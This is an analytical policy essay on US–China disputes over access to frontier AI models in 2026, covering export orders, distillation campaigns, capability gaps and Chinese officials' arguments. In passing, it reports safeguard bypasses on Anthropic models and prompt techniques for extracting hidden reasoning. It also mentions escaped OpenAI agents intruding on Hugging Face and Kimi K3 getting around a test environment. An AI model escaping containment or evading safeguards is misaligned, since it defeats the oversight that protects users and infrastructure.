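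Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration.

If that is right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from anyone, because a hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 the same evening.

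The finding comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much guidance they had, and a flaw is much easier to spot once someone has pointed to the right stretch of code. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be a striking concession from the department that had issued the order, but this is also Anthropic's account.

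Officials could reply that the bypass worried them more than the flaws it was used to find. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so a bypass that unlocks one harmless task might unlock worse ones. Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses from "universal" ones, which open up a whole class of harmful behaviour, and said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5. The government had much less reason to be confident of that three days after the model's release. Its concern justified urgent testing and perhaps a short pause for everyone, but not restrictions based on nationality, since the bypass works just as well for an American attacker.

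Nor does the Amazon report explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which never had the cybersecurity blocks that the researchers got around.

### Chinese military intelligence

A possible explanation comes from one person familiar with the matter, who told Semafor's Albergotti that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House learned of it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company about the bypass and the export controls.

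Fortune (2026) cited Semafor for a suspicion that the group had already used the bypass that Amazon found, but Semafor's article, as updated on 13 June, does not include that claim. The article also describes Mythos as a model launched in April, two months before Mythos 5, so the suspected access may have been to the earlier Mythos Preview.

In its September report, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil either Mythos model, but that does not settle the matter, because a group could use a model without trying to copy it. The claim still rests on one unnamed source and is too weak to support much of the case for the order.

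A better-documented example involves a weaker model. Anthropic describes a user who it thinks was probably affiliated with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The user uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military sites, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user thought the answers came from Kimi, but Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude.

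So the Chinese military can end up using an American model for intelligence work. But the example is weak evidence that it needs American models, because this user had chosen a Chinese one, in keeping with the official preference for technology that no foreign government can switch off. Routing the work through Claude also sent the surveillance data to an American company, which the PLA is unlikely to have wanted.

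The military argument is stronger for model weights. An intelligence service that stole them would escape the developer's monitoring and filters. Theft by insiders is a real risk. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Security checks on the few employees who can copy the weights would address this risk directly, unlike cutting off chatbot users.

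### The accusations of distillation

China's developers are more likely to gain from access to American models by distilling them. OpenAI has complained about the practice since early 2025, and in February 2026 it sent a House committee a memo on the subject, as Mahmood, a witness before that committee, noted in April. Also in February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that foreign laboratories could build the copied abilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems without the original safeguards.

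Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made the accusation official in a White House memorandum in April. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he conceded that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, but objected that they are similar and cheaper, and that the copiers can deliberately remove security features.

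Anthropic's September report extended the charge to seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training |
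| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some of its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned up reasoning to train its GLM models |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | – | No count given | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors |
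| MiniMax | – | No count given | Ran a resale service through a shell company to harvest exchanges |

Most of the traffic came through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. The developers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before answering, because a student model can learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Claude's raw reasoning is normally hidden, so the developers tried prompts that might reveal it. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

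The periods in the table differ, so the counts do not show which company copied fastest. Anthropic had already told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Some of those exchanges are probably included in the 151 million.

Zhipu's campaign matters most for national security because its researchers targeted the cybersecurity skills of American models before releasing GLM-5.3. They tried Fable first but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies had not kept Zhipu out, but the filters on Fable's answers protected its cybersecurity skills.

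On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory that named six companies. These were StepFun and every company in the table except Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies called the campaigns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They estimate that the companies extracted billions of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

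The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives the fullest account of the agencies' case. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it acquired through distillation. They are more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing that the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web rightly warns against reading this as a claim that Beijing directed them.

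### China's reply, and what outsiders can check

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls the charges groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson says that distillation is a neutral technique AI companies everywhere use, including American ones, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accuses the United States of "double standards" and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data. It offers talks, and promises "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

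The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate method. The charge of double standards also has some merit. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that American academics and small developers used to worry that they were breaking the same terms of service, and that no one took action against them. But the American complaint also covers stolen cards, false identities and customers' data sent abroad without their knowledge. The ministry's statement does not address these, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

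Outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind the accusations, but they can estimate whether the numbers are large enough to matter. Interconnects did this with the February figures. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it calculated that Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million together came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The author's team had fine-tuned Olmo 3, an American open model, on a set of 20 billion tokens, so amounts that large could have made a real difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were barely enough for a small experiment.

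Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, though much of that text may never have become training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research tools, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Quantity is also a crude measure because, according to Interconnects, training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate its own attempts and improve by trial and error. Interconnects concluded in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories could do. The September figures might change that judgement, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor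 Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

The copying very likely happened, because several companies and three agencies give closely matching accounts of the methods. How much it contributed to Chinese models is unknown.

### Can limits on access stop the copying?

Chinese laboratories ran these campaigns even though American companies already denied them access, which complicates the argument for stopping distillation by excluding more people. Uren describes the large grey market that makes the campaigns possible. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China buy access to Claude for as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Intermediaries supply foreign phone numbers and forged documents, and will travel to poor countries to recruit real people for identity checks. Transfer stations, which resell access, can charge so little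 partly because they also sell logs of their customers' exchanges to model developers.

Uren writes that the June order probably would have prevented distillation of Fable 5, but only because it effectively stopped everyone from using the model. He expects the grey market to adapt to milder restrictions. Penalties for particular companies seem more promising to him, but he doubts that Washington will risk its wider relationship with China to impose them. He cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Department had planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a confrontation.

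Anthropic has had more success by changing what people get when they try to copy Claude. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, the company also stopped new API accounts from editing the text that precedes Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. Account holders who appear to be resellers may have to verify their identity.

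Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the new methods cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The company also said that distillers now extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two statements may well describe the same measurement, since a 10- to 100-fold drop is a drop of 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the methods would also look more effective if distillers had learned to hide better.

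Even so, the approach has little effect on ordinary users. Some developers had to update their software, and EconoTimes reports that the new filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. In September, the three agencies made a more troubling suggestion, that companies give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of finding out.

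### How long is the American lead?

The fourth argument is that limits keep the United States ahead. When the agencies published their advisory, an official quoted by MeriTalk urged AI companies to protect themselves against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap". Anthropic wrote to lawmakers in June that distillation turned American research into a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

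The national-security argument for limiting access, as distinct from the industrial-policy one, is that it gives defenders time to prepare. If American models learn to find a new class of software flaws six months before anyone else's, banks and power companies have six months to repair their systems before a hostile government or a criminal gang has the same tool. The strength of the argument depends on how long the lead is.

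Raschka (2026) gives the most recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of abilities. On 3 December the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

In cybersecurity the gap looks about twice as long. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry found that the best open-weight model in this field, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the closed models had six to seven months earlier.

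Part of the difference comes from which skills are measured. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, which is close to Raschka's figure. This suggests that Chinese developers are further behind in hacking than in most other skills. Safeguards like those that frustrated Zhipu may be one reason, though nobody has shown this.

The cybersecurity estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates from 16 October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the newer model may have narrowed the gap. Raschka's figure also depends on the date, because it grows by one day every day between releases. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out.

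The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. According to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

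These figures compare models that anyone can download with models that anyone can pay to use, so they don't quite measure the gap between the United States and China. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and his comparison presumably excludes models like Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. The comparison is still useful to American officials because downloadable models are the ones an attacker without a laboratory can get.

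A lead of three to seven months is useful but too short to rely on. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per release. That model was half a year behind the frontier by Epoch's measure. If Anthropic's tests are right, the United States had no lead on the flaws in the Amazon report.

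Limits on access to models also may not account for much of the lead. Interconnects argues that limits on chips have a far larger effect than limits on distillation could. The October countermeasures should test this. If Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude's reasoning and have really lost most of their access to it, their next generation of models should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three weeks after Anthropic announced its results, which is too soon to show whether this will happen.

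### Do the limits help Chinese competitors?

Critics of the June order argued that it would drive customers to the companies it was meant to hold back. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, summarises this argument from a CNBC report. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 reportedly already matched leading American models on some cybersecurity tests, and companies such as Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese open-weight models. Lindy, an AI start-up, had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek.

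These examples do not show that the order drove anyone away. Lindy switched to save money, and low cost also attracted Coinbase and Shopify. Lower prices would tempt customers even without the Commerce Department's order. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model at 60% of the price.

Demand in China suggests the opposite. American companies shut out Chinese customers more completely than any others, yet Chinese demand for Claude still supports an industry of intermediaries. Steep discounts no doubt add to that demand.

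The order did give customers a new reason to worry about reliability. A company in Toronto that had built Fable 5 into its product lost access overnight through no fault of its own. No government can switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. For a business planning years ahead, this may matter more than a few points on a benchmark. Customers in the allied countries whose infrastructure Helberg wanted to protect have the most reason to think so. A limit that applied only to China would not give them this worry.

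The argument is still a prediction when applied to engineers. The order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models they were helping to build, and if the ban had lasted, some of them would surely have looked for work elsewhere, perhaps in China. Lutnick exempted them after two weeks, probably before many could change jobs.

Customers who want a model that nobody can take away now also have an American option. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

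## China's case against the limits

Chinese officials object to American limits on AI for four reasons. They say that Washington defines national security too broadly, that no country may put its own security above that of others, that AI should not be one country's monopoly, and that blocking access widens the gap between rich and poor countries. In 2026 they began to argue as well that American models such as Mythos endanger China's own infrastructure.

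### From "monopoly" to "overstretching"

China's oldest complaint is about monopoly. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) a year after the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips. In it, China claimed an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and called for AI to be available "under open-source terms". It opposed "exclusive groups" that keep others from developing AI, and barriers that countries create through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

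The initiative does not mention overstretching national security, but it includes a call for developers to keep AI under human control at all times. China was therefore combining that demand with complaints about access nearly three years before Xi did so in Shanghai. The target of the complaints was clear. Global Times reported in November 2023 that Chinese officials presented the initiative as a strong objection to "certain countries'" monopoly and unilateral restrictions.

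Premier Li Qiang extended the complaint to companies at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He said that if countries engaged in monopoly, controls and restrictions, AI would become "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", in TechCentral's translation. The complaint about companies would still apply if every export control ended, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose which countries to serve. China is also one of the few countries with leading AI companies, but Li promised to share Chinese advances, particularly with developing countries. He admitted in the same speech that China was short of chips and computing power, Taipei Times reported, so he was speaking for China as well as for poorer countries.

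Xi's speech in July 2026 shifted the dispute to what counts as "security". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, describe his objection to overstretching the term as a longstanding Chinese complaint. Xi also repeated Li's theme of cooperation, saying that AI should be a "symphony" and not one country's "solo performance".

By September, officials were calling the limits a security risk. At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the CAC, listed five security risks of AI. According to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), the second was extreme loss of control and the fifth was "technological hegemony", which includes export controls.

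| Date | Speaker | Complaint | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry | Monopolies, exclusive groups and coercive measures obstruct other countries | An equal right to AI |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang | AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies | Companies share the blame |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Countries overstretch national security and put their own security first | The dispute is about security |
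| 1 September 2026 | Wang Lihong | Export controls are part of "technological hegemony" | Hegemony is listed as a security risk of AI |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin | Countries use "national security" to justify controls and closed ecosystems | Closed models count as barriers |

The change is useful to Beijing because Washington can answer a complaint about lost trade by saying that security comes first, but that answer does not work against a complaint that the limits make people less secure.

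### How well the complaints hold up

The Chinese verb for "overstretch", 泛化, means to generalise. China's complaint is that a reason that may be sound for one product is used to justify limits on many. Biden's officials had promised to put a high fence around only a "small yard" of sensitive technologies. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the yard kept growing as Washington added chips, equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

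Events in 2026 partly support this argument. The Commerce Department extended its controls to two models that people could use only over the internet, and later to chips for data centres with large Chinese customers. But it also loosened its rules on the H200 chip and deleted the entry for model weights from its control list.

The June order against Anthropic is probably the best example of overstretching, since it invoked national security to block uses as ordinary as a nurse in Toronto asking a chatbot about drug interactions. But it is an awkward example for China because the order changed almost nothing for users on the mainland.

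China also defines national security broadly. A June 2026 article in the People's Daily opens with the claim that AI is redrawing the boundaries of national security, and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, counts AI-generated political rumours among the threats to it. Beijing could reply that censoring chatbots in China does not stop Canada from building its own, whereas American export controls do restrict other countries. But Beijing is drafting its own export controls, which weakens that argument.

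No government could literally meet Xi's demand that no country place its security above that of others, because every government looks after its own people first. The 2023 initiative's call for "common" security suggests a more useful reading, roughly that a country should not make itself safer by making others less safe. Limits on chips plainly fail this test, because American officials want the Chinese military to be weaker than it would otherwise be. Most of what rival armies do, including China's, also fails it. Mythos is a more interesting case because the model can protect one country's networks and break into another's.

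The monopoly complaint has become harder to defend as Chinese models have improved. During the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it called the world's largest open-source model. By December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best model sold to the public. The complaint is stronger for the most capable hacking models, which a few American companies offer only to selected customers.

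Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech, argues that artificial technical barriers "only widen the gap" between rich and poor countries "and increase risk". The same passage says that many developing countries lack computing power, data and skilled people. American limits on models explain little of this shortage, because most developing countries can use American models if they can pay. The November rule's treatment of chips is the best evidence for the Chinese complaint, and the rule is newer than any of the speeches. Under it, a data centre company in São Paulo may have to wait until its supplier has a licence for advanced chips, while a qualifying American competitor in the same city does not.

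China's own offers to close the gap are modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, and 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning tool. Free model weights are worth far more to these countries. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that some analysts also see the open-weight strategy as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards, but a clinic in Nairobi that saves money with a free Chinese model benefits whatever the motive.

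### Chen Yixin's article

Chen, whose ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police, is the most senior public advocate of the argument about China's own safety. On 13 September 2026 he published a long article in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's magazine. *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (Caixin, 2026) gives the article's original title, which calls for a "security barrier" around AI and for its healthy and orderly development. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (David Cowhig, 2026) translates the opening, in which Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers. He describes innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline.

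He then lists six risks, which the finance site JRJ reproduces in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The first concerns political security, and the others concern cyberattacks, espionage, lopsided technological development, social governance and war. Chen says that AI products in China have more than 500 million users, and that hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk.

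The second passage, on Mythos, is slightly more careful in Chinese than in most headlines. Chen describes the threat as the people who hold such tools, and calls Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber signs (标志) of a change in which AI makes it much faster to find software flaws and write malicious code. He writes that attack and defence are becoming fully automatic, with AI fighting AI. He says some countries and organisations can now find flaws in large numbers, link them into a path through a network and complete a complicated break-in. In his account, this greatly reduces the skill and money an attack needs, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

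His description of the technology is sound. According to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model, found thousands of serious flaws on its own, some in decades-old code. Western governments have issued similar warnings. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said frontier models could change cyber operations within months.

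Martin points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and that although reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, attacks had not risen in proportion. Chen also did not mention China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Days before his article appeared, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws automatically and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

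Chen's fourth risk is the American limits. He writes that "relevant countries" use their lead and invoke national security to blacklist companies, control technology, monopolise standards and build closed ecosystems, which keeps others from importing advanced technology and equipment. Under his third risk, he blames Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products for large leaks of data abroad. A spy chief with that concern is unlikely to want Chinese power companies to upload their software to Anthropic's servers, so his complaint about the limits doesn't seem to be a demand for access to Mythos.

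China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen proposed a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, new laws, and more research on chips and basic software. Chen wants China to be able to buy what it needs for advanced AI and also to make it domestically.

### Why missing access can weaken a defender

Others take the argument further than Chen does. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China could not let Americans be the only ones to have it. Zhou sells security software and gains from alarm about hacking, but there is a good technical reason to think that a country without such a model is easier to attack.

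Suppose a company in Wuhan writes the software that controls the pumps at a hundred Chinese waterworks, and the software has a flaw that nobody has noticed. A company with access to Mythos can search its own products for such flaws and repair them before an attacker finds them, but the company in Wuhan has to search with a weaker model. If an American intelligence agency uses Mythos to search the pump software, it may find a flaw that the company could not have found with its own tools. Chinese open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, so the agency could keep that advantage for half a year before the company caught up, and by then the agency might have a better model.

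Access to a strong model also lets defenders practice for attacks. Cisco (2026), in its Chinese-language guide *打造强大安全护盾*, says that working with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber changed how it models attackers and therefore what it advises customers to do. Cisco sells security products too, so this is partly advertising. Still, a company that has watched a model break into its own test network knows more about what to look for than one that has only read about it. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5-Cyber only to selected defenders, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

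Chinese officials seem to feel this weakness. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that they were privately worried about a model they could not get and feared someone could turn it into an offensive weapon.

The disadvantage is limited because much of the world runs the same software. When an American company uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in a web browser, a bank in Shanghai that uses the browser gets the fix too. The exclusion hurts most where China has replaced foreign software with its own, because foreign partners are unlikely to be checking products such as Chinese pump controllers. China's drive for self-reliance has made it harder for foreigners to switch off some of its infrastructure, but it may also have made that infrastructure easier for them to break into for now.

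If Chinese defenders had Mythos to search Chinese software for flaws, they could use it to search American software too. American companies could instead keep the model to themselves and report the flaws they find in Chinese products. But they would hesitate, because Chinese rules require a supplier that learns of a flaw to tell the industry ministry within two days, and the American companies could not be sure who would see the report after that.

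Zhou's comparison to nuclear weapons also weakens the demand for access, because governments do not share nuclear weapons with their rivals. Zhou proposes that China build its own version of Mythos. This would give China a deterrent, but it would also add a second model that can find flaws.

### Are open weights safer?

Another answer from Chinese developers is to make models available to everyone. They argue that open-weight models help security teams, who can inspect, modify and run them for defence, The Straits Times reports. A team that has the weights can study what happens inside the model, test it without limit and retrain it for a particular job. But the weights are billions or trillions of numbers, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads source code.

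The best example comes from the American company Hugging Face. After the July intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents, it said it had used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

An investigator has to show the model malicious code and ask what it does, how it got in and what it would have done next. An attacker might ask the same questions, and a filter that can't distinguish the two may block both. An investigator with an open-weight model can also keep the evidence on the company's own computers, which matters when the logs contain customers' passwords.

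The case is limited evidence because it was one investigation and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. It is also unclear how much of GLM-5.2's advantage came from its open weights and how much from its looser restrictions. A closed model with its cybersecurity filters switched off might have done as well, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer such models to defenders they trust. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a waterworks in Wuhan, which can download GLM-5.2 without anyone's approval, has little hope of getting onto an American list.

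An extortionist can do the same, and can also retrain the model without Z.ai's knowledge to drop any remaining safeguards. Open weights also don't guarantee that the model itself will behave well. In August, for example, Kimi K3 got around the British AI Security Institute's test environment.

Chinese officials do not treat openness as a guarantee of safety. Chen warns that open-source agent tools such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, can let outsiders take control of a user's device and leak sensitive information. Wang said that many of the add-on "skills" for such agents were unsafe, and that an attacker could turn a high-privilege agent from a capable assistant into an undercover accomplice. OpenClaw is software that lets a model act on a computer, not a set of weights, but the same reasoning applies to open weights, since OpenClaw was insecure even though anyone could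 inspect its code.

Open weights probably help defenders most when the model is good enough to be useful and attackers already have something similar. Publishing the first model that can do what Mythos does would be much riskier, because attackers could start using it immediately while hospitals and water utilities took months to install security patches.

### Distrust of a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of control for two years, but the state-owned *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's calls as a "Cold War" tactic. The attack shows what the paper thought its readers would believe. It doesn't show that the leadership had rejected a slowdown, because the paper is a weak guide to official policy.

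The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies and accuses Chinese laboratories of copying its models. Amodei also believes that democracies should dominate AI and that this requires export controls against China, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026). When the leader in AI proposes that everyone slow down, those behind will notice that this would keep the leader ahead.

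A slowdown that bound only American laboratories would help Chinese ones catch up. Calling a slowdown a Cold War tactic therefore makes sense only if it also binds China or comes with tighter limits on Chinese access to chips and models. Beijing would benefit from asking exactly what a slowdown would require of each side before dismissing it.

Chinese researchers have become suspicious too. On 13 September, the day Chen's article came out, a DeepSeek engineer named Liu Shengyu published a blog post that spread widely. He predicted that advanced AI would lead either to communism or to the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations hold most of the power. In the second future, a few technology companies would control most resources and everyone else would have only weak AI. Liu said he stays at DeepSeek because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly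 and cheaply. He compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison Zhang rightly calls abhorrent.

Readers on the Chinese sites Zhihu and Xiaohongshu mostly supported him. Some dismissed Amodei's warnings as tired alarmism, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". These are comments under a viral post, so they are weak evidence of what the average Chinese engineer thinks. But the state-owned outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically, and it was still online five days later, so the censors evidently tolerate the view.

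Zhang finds the hostility striking because these researchers know the American AI community better than almost anyone else in China. Until recently they thought they shared the same hopes and business sense as their American colleagues, and many are now furious to learn that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls to find out what American companies really want, and often miss how sincerely people at those companies hold their beliefs. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained Amodei's view of democracy and AI to a Chinese acquaintance, who found it almost too simple to be the whole story.

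Liu writes in his post that he expects AI to match him within a year at the specialised programming he loves. He keeps working on AI because he thinks that if he stopped, other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway. Amodei might recognise this reasoning, since people at American laboratories often give much the same reason for carrying on. Each side cites the other's determination, and distrust makes it harder for either to believe that the other would slow down.

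### Can a dangerous model be wrongly restricted?

In the same article, Chen calls the abilities of American models a serious danger and objects to American limits on technology. Someone who thinks the limits make the danger worse can hold both views consistently, though many American readers will see a contradiction.

The best case for the Chinese position is that, as seen from Beijing, the limits on Mythos do nothing about the main danger and take away one means of defence. They keep the model from foreigners, but the US government and the companies it trusts still have it, and these include the people Chen fears most. China can therefore consistently object to the limits while holding that AI is dangerous.

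The American answer can start from Chen's own statement that these models greatly lower the skill and money an attack requires. If so, every additional user is a possible attacker, and some will attack China. A filter that stops a ransomware gang from using a model protects a hospital in Chengdu as well as one in Cleveland. The woman in the example may dislike her armed neighbour, but she would be in more danger if all forty households on the street bought guns, particularly if some of the buyers were burglars. Giving everyone the most advanced AI, as Liu wants, would spread hacking tools in the same way.

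Both answers are good, and they apply to different limits. The American answer justifies keeping a dangerous model from the general public, including Americans. It is a much weaker justification for restricting access by nationality, since Americans can misuse a model too. The Chinese answer is a fair objection to limits based on nationality, but not to restricting a model until defenders have had time to prepare.

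China's case against the limits does not offer its own rule for who should get access. An official who says that Mythos is dangerous and that the United States should not decide alone who gets it ought to explain who should decide, and on what grounds they could refuse. Xi did not explain this in Shanghai. Chen's call for open exchange and the sharing of achievements does not help much with a model that can break into a power grid, because sharing such a model is itself dangerous.

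Z.ai, a Chinese company, has come closer to an answer than the officials have. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, so nobody in China or abroad could download them.

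## China's own limits on access to its AI

Z.ai itself decided to hold back GLM-5.3. By then, the Chinese government had begun setting its own limits, first on who could buy an AI company with Chinese roots and later on which technology could leave the country.

### The Manus decision

In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, Rong (荣, 2026) describes China's ban on Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up. Manus attracted great attention in spring 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December the US company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation. In April 2026 the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and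 told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

The office published its decision, so this part is officially confirmed. It acted under foreign investment rules, which concern who owns a company, and did not have to show that anyone had exported anything. The United States also reviews foreign takeovers on security grounds. The case was unusual because Manus had already left China. A think tank at Fudan University calls this "going abroad by taking a bath" (洗澡式出海), meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origin before selling itself to foreigners.

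The decision did not stop foreigners from using Manus. It stopped an American company from owning the technology and the team behind it.

New State Council rules on overseas investment followed on 1 July. The rules let Beijing unwind completed deals and block unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). The government also set up a channel for reporting people who evade export controls, for example by sending technology through a third country.

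### The reported meetings with developers

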